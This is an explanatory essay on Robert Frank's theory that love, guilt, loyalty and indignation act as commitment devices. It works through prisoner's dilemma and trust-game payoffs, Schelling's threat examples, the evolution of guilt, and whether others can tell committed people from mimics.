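# Emotions as Commitment Devices and the Distrust of Calculating Helpers

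## Why a helper who weighs the costs can be hard to rely on

People tend to trust a friend who helps at once more than one who first works out what they would lose by helping. One explanation, which the economist Robert Frank developed in the 1980s, treats love, loyalty, guilt and indignation as commitment devices. A commitment device is anything that removes or outweighs a later temptation to break a promise or drop a threat. On Frank's account, people who feel such an emotion keep their commitments even when doing so no longer benefits them, and if others can tell, they will want them as friends, spouses or business partners. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* credits Frank with the wider suggestion that morality evolved to help people commit to otherwise irrational behaviour, and finds that this suggestion has played a surprisingly small part in scientific debate.

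A case from moral philosophy illustrates the intuition, although the philosopher who made it famous had another purpose. A man sees his wife and a stranger drowning, in equal danger, and can save only one. Charles Fried set out the case in 1970, in a book arguing that nobody's interests may take priority merely because of who that person is. Fried thought it absurd to make the man toss a coin, so he looked for a principle that would let him save his wife. His answer, as the philosopher Daniel Callcut reconstructs it, was that chance had already served as a fair lottery, since the stranger's spouse might just as easily have been the one in a position to help.

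Bernard Williams objected to looking for a justification for saving one's wife. A husband who thinks both that this is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in situations of this kind has, Williams wrote, "one thought too many". His wife might hope that his whole motivating thought would be that this was his wife.

Williams was worried about the authority claimed for moral theory over love, and reliability was a side issue. But Smyth (2018), in *Integration and Authority*, retells the story from the drowning wife's point of view, and for her reliability is most of what matters. She is calm at first because she expects a loving husband to save his wife. Then she remembers that hers was reading Kantian moral philosophy at breakfast, and she sees him take out a coin to decide whom to save.

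In a 1971 paper on how natural selection could favour helping those who help in return, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers imagined someone who wrongs a partner and then makes amends out of self-interest, with no feeling behind it. He advised distrusting this "subtle cheater", because someone who makes amends out of calculation may cheat later if circumstances favour it. For example, the cheater might be unlikely to get caught, or the victim might be unlikely to survive. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) quote the passage in *Cooperate without looking*.

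The amends in this story are real and leave the victim better off, but the victim has no reason to expect the same treatment next time. This is the problem with a calculating helper, someone who weighs the costs and benefits before deciding whether to help.

### A promise that costs nothing to break

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Let the players be Ann and Bob, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

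| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Ann defects | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 6 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting leaves her 2 better off either way, and the same is true for Bob. Two players who care only about their own payoffs will therefore both defect and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both cooperated.

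Suppose Ann and Bob talk beforehand and each promises to cooperate. Their promises don't change the payoffs in the table. Ann's best reply is to defect whether or not she believes Bob, and if she believes him, she expects to collect 6 by doing so. Bob can work this out, so her promise gives him no information about what she will do. This is true even if both would sincerely prefer that they both keep their word.

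The difficulty is easier to see if Bob moves first and Ann knows his choice before she makes hers. Once Bob has cooperated, Ann earns 6 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, so she defects. Bob foresees this and defects, and Ann ends up with 2. If she had been able to bind herself in advance to cooperate if he did, Bob would have cooperated and she would have earned 4. This is a commitment problem, a situation in which a person would gain by being bound to a future act that will not be in their interest when the time comes.

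A one-sided commitment does not always help the person who makes it. In the version where both move at once, if Ann must cooperate and Bob is free to do as he likes, Bob takes 6 and Ann gets nothing. Ann's commitment helps her only if Bob can see it and his choice depends on it, or if it attracts a partner who is also committed. The second happens through partner choice, in which people reward good partners by choosing them and punish bad ones by leaving.

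Calculating players can do better than this if they expect to meet again. Suppose each round has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, and that after any defection both players defect in every later round. On average, nine more rounds lie ahead. If Ann defects now, she gains 2 but loses 2 in each later round, or 18 on average. She therefore keeps cooperating and looks like a loyal partner.

Trivers's circumstances can change which choice is better for Ann. If the chance of another round drops below one half, the expected future loss drops below 2 and she does better by defecting. The same is true at the original 90 percent if the chance that Bob will notice a single defection is less than one in nine. Ann's motives are the same in all these cases. Her good record comes from a period when cooperating was better for her, so it is weak evidence about what she will do when it isn't. Her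 calculation is also likely to change when Bob most needs to rely on her, such as when he is ill, ruined or not looking.

Experimenters often study the same problem with money, in the trust game. In a typical version, the sender starts with 10 units and may pass any number of them to the receiver. The experimenter triples this amount, and the receiver decides how much, if any, to return. If the sender passes all 10, the receiver holds 30, and returning half would leave both with 15. But in a single anonymous round, a receiver who cares only about money returns nothing. A sender who expects this passes nothing, so the sender finishes with 10 and the receiver with 0. A binding commitment to return half would earn the receiver 15, but the receiver has no way to make one.

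The game separates trust from trustworthiness, which people tend to mix up in everyday talk. The amount sent measures trust, or how much others rely on a person, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness, or how reliably that person behaves. Neither measure is perfect, since a sender may just be generous or enjoy a gamble, but researchers can use them to examine whether the people who attract trust are the ones who repay it.

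### How losing an option can help

Having more options normally does a person no harm, because they can ignore the bad ones. But it can hurt them when someone else has to act first and guess which option they will take. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with first making clear, in 1956, how bargainers might benefit from being able to limit their own choices.

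Schelling's best example of a promise involves a kidnapper who loses his nerve. He would like to let his prisoner go, provided she doesn't inform on him, and she would gladly agree. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* explains the snag: once free she will be grateful, but she will have no reason left to keep her word. So her freedom to go to the police, which looks like an asset, is what keeps her locked up. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, suggests a grim way out. If the prisoner has done something that would expose her to blackmail, she can confess it to the kidnapper. If she hasn't, she might do such a thing in front of him. She can still inform on him afterwards, but now it would cost her more than silence, and he can afford to open the door. (Whether gratitude could do the same work without the blackmail is, in effect, the question Frank took up.)

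Threats raise the same difficulty. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that a threat is inherently implausible because carrying it out usually hurts the person who made it. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online discussion of the book, includes Schelling's example of two drivers. The first driver parks across a road, making a passive threat, and any collision is now up to the second driver. The second driver can threaten to ram the parked car unless it moves, but ramming it would still be a choice, and a bad one. To be believed, the second driver has to "arrange to have to collide", for example by speeding up until the brakes can no longer stop the car in time. This works as long as the person in the parked car is watching and still has time to move.

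In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier quote Schelling on how people commit themselves legally by filing suit, reputationally by taking a public position, physically by gathering speed before an intersection, and emotionally by becoming obsessed. Filing suit or taking a public position changes the external consequences of backing down, which Fessler and Quintelier call objective commitment. Their examples include a retirement account with a penalty for early withdrawal, and Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens sing. With an obsession, the only consequence of backing down is how it feels, which they call subjective commitment.

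They also don't count emotions as commitment devices. They reserve the term for actions that someone takes on purpose to make a commitment hold, because calling an emotion a device means splitting the person into a strategist and a creature with feelings whom the strategist manages. Frank's usage and the definition given at the start are both broader. The disagreement is partly about words, but also about whether people choose what binds them. Odysseus chose to be tied up, whereas hardly anyone falls in love in order to become a credible spouse. If love does bind people, something other than their own planning must have produced it.

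### Whose costs the helper is weighing

So far, "calculating" has mostly meant weighing one's own costs, as Trivers's cheater and Ann do. In an example from Hoffman and colleagues, people suspect the same of a colleague who, when asked to proofread a paper, wants to know how many pages it has.

The husband on the deck differs from a helper who weighs the costs, because Fried stipulated that he could make the rescue "at no risk or cost to himself". His extra thought is whether a principle that gives his wife and the stranger equal standing allows him to prefer one of them. He is an impartial helper, someone who helps because a principle that counts everyone equally requires it.

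Philosophers have held much more demanding versions of that principle than Fried's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) cites Henry Sidgwick, who thought it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. It also recounts William Godwin's notorious case of 1793. A building is on fire, and a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write a book that will improve thousands of lives, or a chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were his wife or mother. The fault in this rescuer isn't selfishness, since he gives up someone he presumably loves to benefit strangers.

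With the payoffs above, impartial calculation removes the commitment problem that self-interested calculation creates. Suppose Ann counts Bob's payoff as much as her own. If Bob cooperates, their combined payoff is 8 if she cooperates and 6 if she defects. If he defects, the totals are 6 and 4. She therefore cooperates whatever he does, and two players like her get 4 each without promising anything.

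This result depends on Ann and Bob being the only people in the game. If the receiver in a trust game has 30 units and can donate them to a famine charity, a strictly impartial receiver may well do so, because hungry strangers need the money more than the sender does. The receiver keeps nothing, and the sender still loses 10. An impartial partner can therefore let people down when somebody else has a stronger claim, whereas a self-interested partner does so when helping becomes too burdensome.

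Smyth grants that defenders of impartial morality have an answer to Williams. A moral theory need not ask anyone to think about permissibility in the middle of a rescue, and most theories recommend training oneself to respond by instinct. The principle can remain as a background condition that the man would not save his wife if it were wrong. This removes the extra thought but does less for the wife's confidence, as a variation of Callcut's shows. Suppose the husband is captain of the ship and a whole group of strangers is in the water near her. His duty now plausibly lies with the group, and the background condition, which made no difference in Fried's case, leads him to save them instead of her. Callcut doubts that love contains a clause limiting devotion to what morality permits. The wife could be certain of rescue only if Callcut is right, and that would leave the strangers at greater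 risk.

The theory of emotions as commitment devices is meant to explain why people distrust those who weigh their own costs. Hoffman and colleagues say explicitly that, under their model, voters should want leaders to think strategically about costs to the public, such as deaths in a war, and should object only when leaders think that way about costs to themselves, such as losing an election. By the same reasoning, people should welcome an impartial helper.

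Yet the same paper also offers the model as an explanation of why people judge actions by their motives, as Kant held and consequentialists dispute, and why they recoil from anyone who treats others as a means. It suggests that a person who uses others is liable to mistreat partners when that becomes expedient, but it leaves open for whom it must be expedient. If it must be expedient for the person doing the mistreating, the argument is again about selfishness and doesn't apply to Godwin. An argument about what is expedient for the world at large would apply to him, but the model would no longer fit, because the temptation in it is a gain to the one who defects. Someone married to a follower of Godwin does have reason to worry that the follower would put an archbishop first, but proof that the follower ignores his own costs wouldn't settle that worry.

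## How love, loyalty, guilt and indignation bind a person

People rarely choose to feel love or guilt, so the theory has to explain how such feelings can bind a person as a contract would. Two economists developed the main version. Jack Hirshleifer circulated *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* in 1984 and published it in 1987, and Frank (1988) devoted a book, *Passions within Reason*, to the idea. Frank says he first thought the idea was his own, then learned that Schelling had outlined it in 1978 and that George Akerlof and Hirshleifer had since developed it. He thought these writers had not explained how others could tell that a person has the feeling, which is a separate problem from how the feeling binds.

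Frank explains how feelings bind a person by comparing them with hunger. Someone who hasn't eaten for days wants to eat because they are hungry, without having to work out that food would be good for them, and anyone who knows this can predict what they will do when food appears. Similarly, the thought of cheating a friend out of money makes a person feel guilty, the guilt makes them want to be honest more than they want the money, and a friend who knows this can believe their promise. A hungry person can still refuse food and a guilty person can still cheat, but both go on feeling bad, so Frank likens a feeling to a tax on acting against it.

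### Guilt as a tax on cheating

With the payoffs used earlier, cheating Bob when he cooperates earns Ann 6 instead of 4. If cheating also makes her feel guilty, and the guilt is as bad for her as losing 3, then cheating is worth only 3 to her, while honesty is still worth 4. If Bob moves first and knows this about her, he cooperates, she does the same, and both get 4. If the guilt were equivalent to a loss of less than 2, she would still cheat but enjoy it less.

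Guilt has a further effect when both players choose at once. Suppose Ann feels guilty only about betraying someone who cooperated with her, and not when they both defect. Her best choice is now to do whatever Bob does, so she has to guess. If guilt takes *g* off her payoff, she does better by cooperating whenever she thinks the chance that Bob will cooperate is above 2/*g*. That threshold is two-thirds when *g* is 3 and one-fifth when *g* is 10. A promise from Bob gave her no information when neither of them could feel guilt, but it can now make her confident enough to cooperate if she thinks he has feelings like hers. Very heavy guilt is dangerous, though, because it leads Ann to cooperate with people who will probably take 6 and leave her with nothing.

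Making a promise may also make a person feel guiltier about letting someone down. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied how communication affects trust and cooperation. Their evidence is consistent with people trying to live up to others' expectations to avoid guilt. If this is right, Ann's promise to Bob raises his expectations, so she would feel worse about letting him down.

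Frank asks readers to imagine losing an envelope with their name on it and $1,000 in cash inside, and to think of someone outside their family who would certainly return it. People who can name someone usually name a close friend. They can't have checked how the friend behaves when nobody will find out, so they must be relying on a belief that the friend would feel terrible about keeping the money. They might not expect the same friend to return a stranger's envelope. Loyalty, in this example, is a readiness to feel guilty about wronging a particular person. Frank concedes that someone who would return $1,000 without hesitation might pocket $50,000, so the amount of guilt needed to keep a person honest depends on what they could gain by cheating.

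Frank thinks people can partly cultivate such feelings, because behaviour shapes character as well as the other way round. In his view, few people can cheat often and stay honest elsewhere. A traveller who leaves no tip in a city they will never revisit saves a few dollars at almost no risk, but making a habit of it could weaken their honesty in other dealings. Although it still annoyed him when a plumber asked for cash, Frank came to see paying his own taxes as an investment in his honesty.

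### Indignation and the stolen briefcase

In Frank's main example of a threat, Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith wants. If Smith steals it, Jones can press charges. He will get the briefcase back and Smith will spend 60 days in jail, but Jones will lose $300 in earnings for the day in court, which leaves him $100 worse off than if he did nothing. Jones is also about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to build a reputation for toughness. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can take the briefcase and ignore any threats.

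But perhaps the theft would make Jones so angry that he would give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see justice done. If Smith knows this, he leaves the briefcase alone and Jones never has to go to court. If every such thief robs a calculating Jones, he loses $200 each time. An angry Jones loses nothing to the thieves he deters and $300 to each of the others, so he loses less overall if his anger deters more than one thief in three.

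Promises and threats lead to losses in different circumstances. Ann gives up 2 every time she keeps her word, so the better her promises are at winning cooperation, the more often she takes that loss. Jones loses only when his threat fails and he has to carry it out. This makes anger look more foolish than it is, because people can see the money wasted on revenge but not the thefts that anger prevented. A failed threat can still be enormously expensive. Frank reckons that Britain could have given every Falkland Islander a Scottish castle and a generous pension for much less than it spent on fighting Argentina over the islands.

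In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) compares vengeful anger to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which wipes out all life if anyone attacks the Soviet Union or tries to disarm the machine. Nobody could want to use such a machine, so it deters an attack only if it is automatic. The enemy must also know about it, and in the film the Soviets have not yet announced it.

Experiments confirm that people will pay to punish. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But Reed and DeScioli (2017) point out in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* that responders often reject offers of less than half.

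Reed and DeScioli also ran their own version of the game online, with a dollar at stake. The responder, an actress working for the experimenters, first sent the proposer a written demand with a short video of her face. When she demanded 70 percent, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50 percent, her expression made no difference, presumably because people already believed she would turn down less. So anger made an implausible threat more believable, as the theory predicts. But since the responder was following a script, the experiment couldn't test whether people who look angry go on to carry out their threats.

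Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Promises and Punishment*, model anger as a response to frustration, so people who get less than they expected become willing to give up money to punish others. They apply this to hold-up problems, in which one side has to invest before knowing whether the other will exploit it. If they are right, a promise exposes the person who makes it to the other side's anger as well as to their own guilt, because it raises the other side's expectations. *Credible Threats* (2025) explains threats similarly, through beliefs and emotions. In an experiment testing this theory, communicated threats led to more costly punishment and deterred the other players from exploiting their position.

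People also differ in how readily they punish, which they must if indignation is to set some of them apart. Frank cites an ultimatum experiment at Yale in which students of economics and commerce were more likely than others to make unfair offers and slower to reject them. According to a 1989 review in The New York Review of Books, he preferred to think that economics attracts less emotional people, but acknowledged that the students may have treated the game as an economics problem and given the textbook answer.

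### Love and the better offer

In love, the temptation is to leave for a better partner. Waiting is lonely and searching takes effort, so most people eventually settle for the best person they have met rather than hold out for the best who would have them. Pinker, following Frank, points out that this policy is sensible but should worry the spouse. Someone richer, kinder or better looking will probably turn up one day, and a person who chose by comparing candidates will then have the same reason to leave. By that time the spouse may have given years to the relationship and passed up other chances.

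Frank compares this with renting a flat. A landlord won't paint the walls in the tenant's favourite colour if the tenant may leave next month for somewhere nicer, and the tenant won't spend money on a home the landlord may soon give to someone else. They solve this with a lease that is expensive for either to break. Marriage laws work a little like leases, but Pinker argues that people needed something else to hold couples together before such laws existed, and that love could do this because people don't decide to feel it and so can't decide to stop. Love also attaches to a person rather than to a list of qualities. Pinker notes that someone who marries an identical twin doesn't also fall in love with the other twin.

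Love might keep someone with a partner in two ways. It might make leaving painful, as guilt makes cheating painful, so that a somewhat better partner is no longer worth the switch. Or it might keep the lover from considering anyone else. The second fits the psychologist Dorothy Tennov's account of limerence, her term for intense infatuation. According to *Love*, an essay developed from a lecture on the evolution of emotions, people in this state seem more or less unable to attend to anything except the person they love. Reed and DeScioli mention research by Gonzaga and colleagues on how smiles, gestures and leaning forward relate to feelings of love and to a partner's estimate of those feelings. That research concerns whether love is visible, and someone could show love clearly and still leave for a better partner.

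If love does keep people from leaving, it also makes them miss out on better partners, as *Love* points out. Being trusted to stay has to be worth more to them than that loss. The loss depends on how often better partners appear and how much better they are. It would have been small if people's ancestors chose among a few similar candidates, and it may be larger now that people meet so many more.

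Love can also fail to get anything in return. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, distinguishes affections, which are lasting goodwill or ill will towards particular people, from passions, which respond to what people do. He argues that either can induce a selfish person to cooperate, but only within limits. King Lear is his example of goodwill failing to do so. Lear gave his elder daughters everything they wanted, which left them no further reason to treat him well.

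### Bringing distant costs forward

Frank's second argument concerns impatience. In the repeated game described earlier, Ann was patient and cooperated because cheating would gain her 2 but later lose her 18 on average. Suppose instead that she is impatient and counts future losses at a tenth of their size. The 18 then feels like 1.8, so she cheats, although she will regret it. If cheating also brings an immediate pang of guilt equivalent to losing 0.5, the total loss feels like 2.3, which is more than the gain of 2, and she stays honest.

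This guilt is far too weak to bind her in a single round. It works here because it adds to a penalty that she already faces but doesn't take seriously enough. It also helps her when nobody can read her feelings, as long as people notice how she behaves.

Ann does have to feel the guilt at the moment of temptation. In *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, Rick and Loewenstein (2008) explain that people feel expected emotions only when the outcome arrives. At the moment of choice, these emotions are only thoughts about the future. If Ann only predicts that she will feel remorse next month, she will discount it along with other future consequences. But thinking about the future can produce a feeling now. In Frank's example, a dieter pictures the social and medical consequences of being overweight and feels anxiety that overcomes the hunger.

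*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) discusses why evolution gave people feelings that restrain impatience when it would seem simpler to have made them more patient. Frank's answer is that evolution modifies what is already there. In Collins's illustration, impatience may have served people well before they lived in complex societies with many chances for repeated trade. It may still have been useful in some situations afterwards, so people evolved feelings that restrained it in others. Collins warns that this story might not be true. He also thinks Frank underrates ordinary calculation, since people adjust their behavior to the probability of getting caught. He adds that people with higher IQs are more trustworthy, and he doubts that they are more emotional.

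Feelings can also make people less patient, as when someone sends an angry email. Scarantino argues in *Exploring the Roles of Emotions in Self-Control* that emotions can help self-control as much as they hinder it, and that people do better by learning to call on the right emotion for the circumstances than by trying to tame their emotions in general.

### When guilt can evolve

The New York Review of Books complained that Frank switches between two claims, that people care less about material benefit than economists think and that they obtain material benefit by an indirect route. The two are compatible if the first is about people's motives and the second is about where those motives came from. Pinker makes this distinction, arguing that people feel sympathy and gratitude because these feelings benefited their ancestors, not because they hope to gain from them.

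Hirshleifer argues that emotional people can survive in competition with selfish calculators only if their feelings bring them greater material gains, and that feeling good about oneself doesn't count. He examined Silver Rule, a strategy related to tit for tat that copies the other player's last move. It lost out to selfish rational play unless its user was likely enough to recognise a selfish opponent.

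In *The Evolution of Guilt* (2016), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor used evolutionary game theory to ask when guilt would be advantageous. This branch of mathematics models which strategies spread through a population when the more successful ones become more common. Because it deals with behaviour rather than feelings, she studied guilt through the behaviour it causes, an approach she also sets out in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (2016). She concluded that guilt can benefit individuals both before and after they behave badly.

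After a defection, the benefit of guilt comes from apology. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players sometimes make mistakes and can then apologise. Some of their partners are "grim triggers", who never cooperate again after a defection. Others make fake apologies and go on defecting. Guilt helps either by making an apology more trustworthy or by making players give up some payoff to apologise.

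The repeated game shows why it might be useful for an apology to require a sacrifice. If Ann defects by accident and Bob never forgives her, she loses 18 on average in later rounds. Someone who cheated and apologised in every round would gain 2 each time, so this would be unprofitable if each apology meant giving up more than 2. Ann rarely slips, so she would willingly give up much more than 2 to avoid losing 18.

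Rosenstock and O'Connor found that guilty apology is more likely to evolve when people interact over long periods, when apologies require a small or moderate sacrifice and when guilt is hard to fake. The first condition limits how far the models support Frank. The models explain guilt among people who will keep dealing with one another, whereas his most striking cases, such as the lost envelope, are one-time chances to cheat without being discovered. Guilt that evolved in long relationships might carry over to such cases, but these models wouldn't show that it benefits people there.

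Frank thinks some of these emotions are innate, but his theory doesn't depend on it, because feelings learned entirely from culture would bind people just as well.

### Where the binding fails

A feeling binds a person only while it lasts. A lease runs for its full term even if the tenant comes to hate the flat, but a spouse who has fallen out of love can start comparing their partner with other people again, and Jones may have calmed down by the time his case reaches court.

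Feelings may also weaken when the stakes rise. Reed and DeScioli argue that emotions respond to costs and benefits. A starving hunter feels less fear of dangerous prey, and people feel less disgust at a festering wound when they are caring for someone they love. This poses a difficulty for the commitment theory, which the same paper defends. If guilt shrinks as the gain from cheating grows, it will be weakest when a partner most needs it, and the person who feels it will be a calculating helper without knowing it. People's doubts about the $50,000 envelope fit this possibility, although guilt of a fixed strength would also fail in that case.

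Feelings that don't adjust cause the opposite problem. Reed and DeScioli mention that people recoil from a dead cockroach even if they know it is sterile. In the same way, a person can feel guilty about an accident they couldn't have prevented, or furious with someone who did nothing wrong. A binding feeling probably can't avoid such errors entirely. Jones gains nothing from his anger once the briefcase is gone, but if he could drop the anger for that reason, it would never have deterred Smith.

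Love can tie people to partners who treat them badly, since an affection, in Hirshleifer's sense, doesn't depend on what the other person does. It can also outlast any prospect of a relationship, which *Love* treats as a puzzle for Frank's theory. The need to be a credible partner explains why love should survive the arrival of someone better, but a rejected suitor has nobody left to reassure and would do best to look for someone else. Yet heartbroken people often withdraw from the rest of life, and some kill themselves.

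Indignation does the most damage when both sides feel it. Frank begins his first chapter with the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families who fought for more than 35 years on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia, where few people trusted the law to settle disputes. Each attack avenged the previous one and provoked the next. On New Year's night in 1888, the Hatfields tried to end the feud by killing the main branch of the McCoys. They set fire to the farmhouse and killed two of Randolph McCoy's children, but he escaped, and he and his relatives spent the following years trying to kill as many Hatfields as they could. Either family could have stopped the killing by leaving the latest attack unavenged. The threat of revenge deterred Smith because he weighed the value of the briefcase against 60 days in jail, but the Hatfields and the McCoys were too angry to consider the consequences.

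## How others can tell a bound person from an imitator

Ann's guilt helped her only because Bob knew about it before he moved. If he hadn't known, he would have defected and she would have ended up with 2, the same as if she had no conscience. Frank (1987) makes the same point about blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where people have to trust one another, being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage.

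Suppose some people always cooperate because they have a conscience, everyone else always defects, and nobody can tell which is which. Let *h* be the share of cooperators. If people meet at random, a cooperator gets 4 with another cooperator and 0 with a defector, which averages 4*h*. A defector gets 6 with a cooperator and 2 with another defector, which averages 4*h* + 2. Defectors therefore average 2 more than cooperators whatever the value of *h*, and if the more successful type becomes more common, cooperators die out. If everyone could recognise a conscience at a glance, cooperators would pair up and get 4 each, leaving defectors to pair with one another and get 2 each. The defectors would then die out instead.

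But if a population trusts anyone who looks honest, a defector who looks honest gets 6 every time. Such a person is a mimic, someone who shows the signs of a binding emotion without being bound by it. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* defends Frank's theory but concedes that once committed people are established, a mutant who only seemed committed could do better than they do.

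Frank and Hirshleifer argue that the emotion that makes people cooperate also produces the outward sign, which makes the sign hard to fake. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, object that "hard to fake" may only mean that nobody has managed it yet. Natural selection would favour any mutation that let defectors give the sign as easily as cooperators do. They think an arms race between deceivers and sceptics could produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation.

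How such signs began is also a puzzle, since the first person to blush can't have gained much if nobody knew what blushing meant. In *Passions within Reason*, Frank suggests that such signs start as by-products. For example, a large toad croaks more deeply than a small one because of its build, and its rivals can then use the croak to judge its size.

### Why honest people and cheats coexist

In Frank's model of a mixed population, people can recognise a conscience, but it takes effort. Suppose that checking a partner always gives the right answer but lowers the checker's payoff by 1. A cooperator gets 4 when paired with another cooperator and 0 when paired with a defector. A cooperator who checks can find another cooperator and get 4 − 1 = 3. One who accepts whoever comes along gets 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile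 when 4*h* is less than 3, that is, when cooperators make up less than 75 percent of the population.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff without checking | Cooperator's payoff with checking | Best choice | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 | Check | 2 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 3 | Check | 2 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3 | Don't check | 5.2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3 | Don't check | 5.6 |

When cooperators make up less than 75 percent of the population, they check potential partners, so defectors can only deal with one another. Cooperators get 3 and defectors get 2, so the share of cooperators rises. Above 75 percent, defectors are so rare that cooperators stop checking. Defectors can then exploit cooperators and get 2 more than cooperators do, so the share of cooperators falls. The share hovers around 75 percent without settling there, because a defector's payoff jumps from 2 to 5 when cooperators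 stop checking.

The 75 percent turning point depends on the cost of checking, *c*. It equals 1 − *c*/4, so it is 90 percent when *c* is 0.4 and 60 percent when *c* is 1.6. If *c* is more than 2, even careful cooperators get less than defectors get from one another, and cooperators disappear. If checking is free, cooperators always check and defectors disappear.

This would explain why most people are honest but some aren't, and why people in honest societies tend to be careless about checking others. But it assumes that mimics never get better at fooling those who check. Frank argued that evolution would favor more scrutiny where cheats did more harm, and *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* observes that a parallel argument applies to deception. With the payoffs here, a cooperator who is fooled gets 0 instead of the 2 from mutual defection, while the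 successful cheat gets 6 instead of 2. The cheat gains twice as much as the victim loses, so cheats may have the stronger incentive to improve.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier reached a similar position without relying on emotion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever brings the highest payoff on each occasion, and so defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who seem disposed to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because constrained maximisers get opportunities that others don't.

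This works only if others can tell what someone's disposition is. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He didn't assume that people are transparent, as computer programs that read each other's code might be.

How much better depends on the payoffs. In Ann and Bob's game, cooperating always costs a player 2 and always gives the partner 4. Let *h* now be the share of constrained maximisers. Suppose they cooperate with a fraction *a* of their own kind, and also, by mistake, with a fraction *b* of straightforward maximisers. Their average payoffs are:

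- constrained maximiser: 2 + 2*ha* − 2(1 − *h*)*b*
- straightforward maximiser: 2 + 4*hb*

The constrained maximiser does better when *a*/*b* is greater than 1 + 1/*h*, where *a* is the chance that constrained maximisers trust one another, *b* is the chance that they trust a cheat, and *h* is their share of the population. The rarer they are, the better they must be at detecting cheats. If they make up three-quarters of the population, they must be at least 2.3 times as likely to trust one another as to trust a cheat. If they make up half, the ratio must be above 3, and if they make up a tenth, it must be above 11. The required ratio never falls below 2, however common they are.

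Some versions of the theory may hold even when detection is imperfect. Friedman and Singh (2009) modelled a taste for vengeance that varies in strength and that others observe imperfectly. They found that it could survive even in large groups where people meet at random.

### Whether the theory makes sense as game theory

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, argue that Frank's theory depends on constrained maximisation, especially after his later revisions, and so inherits its faults. They endorse the game theorist Ken Binmore's criticism of Gauthier and conclude that games with constrained maximisers make no consistent mathematical sense.

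Part of the difficulty is that payoffs in game theory are supposed to include everything a player cares about. If Ann would rather cooperate with Bob than exploit him, 4 and 6 are not her true payoffs, and she isn't playing a prisoner's dilemma. If they are, a disposition to cooperate is a disposition to choose what she likes less, and it is unclear why she would stick to it when the time came. Binmore (2006) was also sceptical that people reliably reveal their strategic dispositions through involuntary facial expressions. He had seen the idea in both Gauthier and Frank, and its latest revival gave him "a weary sense of déjà vu".

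Ross and Dumouchel still think Frank noticed something real, but they think he was wrong to treat emotions as states inside a person. They regard emotions as social signals that get their meaning from cultural conventions. These signals help people settle which game they are playing. For example, a warm greeting might lead someone to treat a meeting as the start of a friendship rather than as a negotiation. On this account, emotions can act as commitment devices in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate if the other will, but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

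Frank replied in the same issue of the journal with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*. As the title suggests, he stood by the claim that people can tell who is sincere. Ross and Dumouchel then responded with *Sincerity is Just Consistency*.

Separating material payoffs from felt ones removes much of the formal problem. Measured in money, Ann and Bob face a prisoner's dilemma. But if Ann feels guilty enough about cheating a cooperator, she prefers cooperating with Bob to exploiting him. If Bob feels the same, they are in an assurance game, much as Ross and Dumouchel argue. Neither has to act against their own preferences, but the feeling must still bring material gains to survive, as Hirshleifer argued.

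Even with this repair, Bob doesn't know which game Ann is playing. A mimic still prefers 6 to 4, and Bob needs a way to find out whether Ann is one. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* suggests setting aside the question of how commitment can be credible and looking at what people do, such as rejecting unfair offers and returning money in trust games. This behavior is good evidence that people have such preferences, but weaker evidence that anyone can identify those people in advance.

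### Feeling love today and defecting tomorrow

An imitator need not be pretending. People could have evolved to feel real love, then lose it and leave when a better partner appears. Someone like this would mean their wedding vows, so their face and voice would show no sign of deceit. They would get all the benefits of being trusted without having to pass up the better partner, so natural selection ought to favour them over people whose love lasts.

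The possibility that a sincere feeling will fade is a bigger problem for Frank's theory than ordinary deceit, because it would remain even if expressions were impossible to fake. Someone who could read another person's current feelings perfectly would still not know how long those feelings would last.

One response is to wait. If a fickle suitor's love has a 10 percent chance of lapsing each month, only 28 percent of such suitors will still be in love after a year, so a long courtship exposes most of them. If their love lapses only when someone better comes along, the courtship would also have to include some real temptation. It may also be that the same mechanism produces the feeling and keeps it going, so that evolution can't easily separate the two. That may be true, but it needs evidence that experiments can't supply if people make their choices soon after a conversation.

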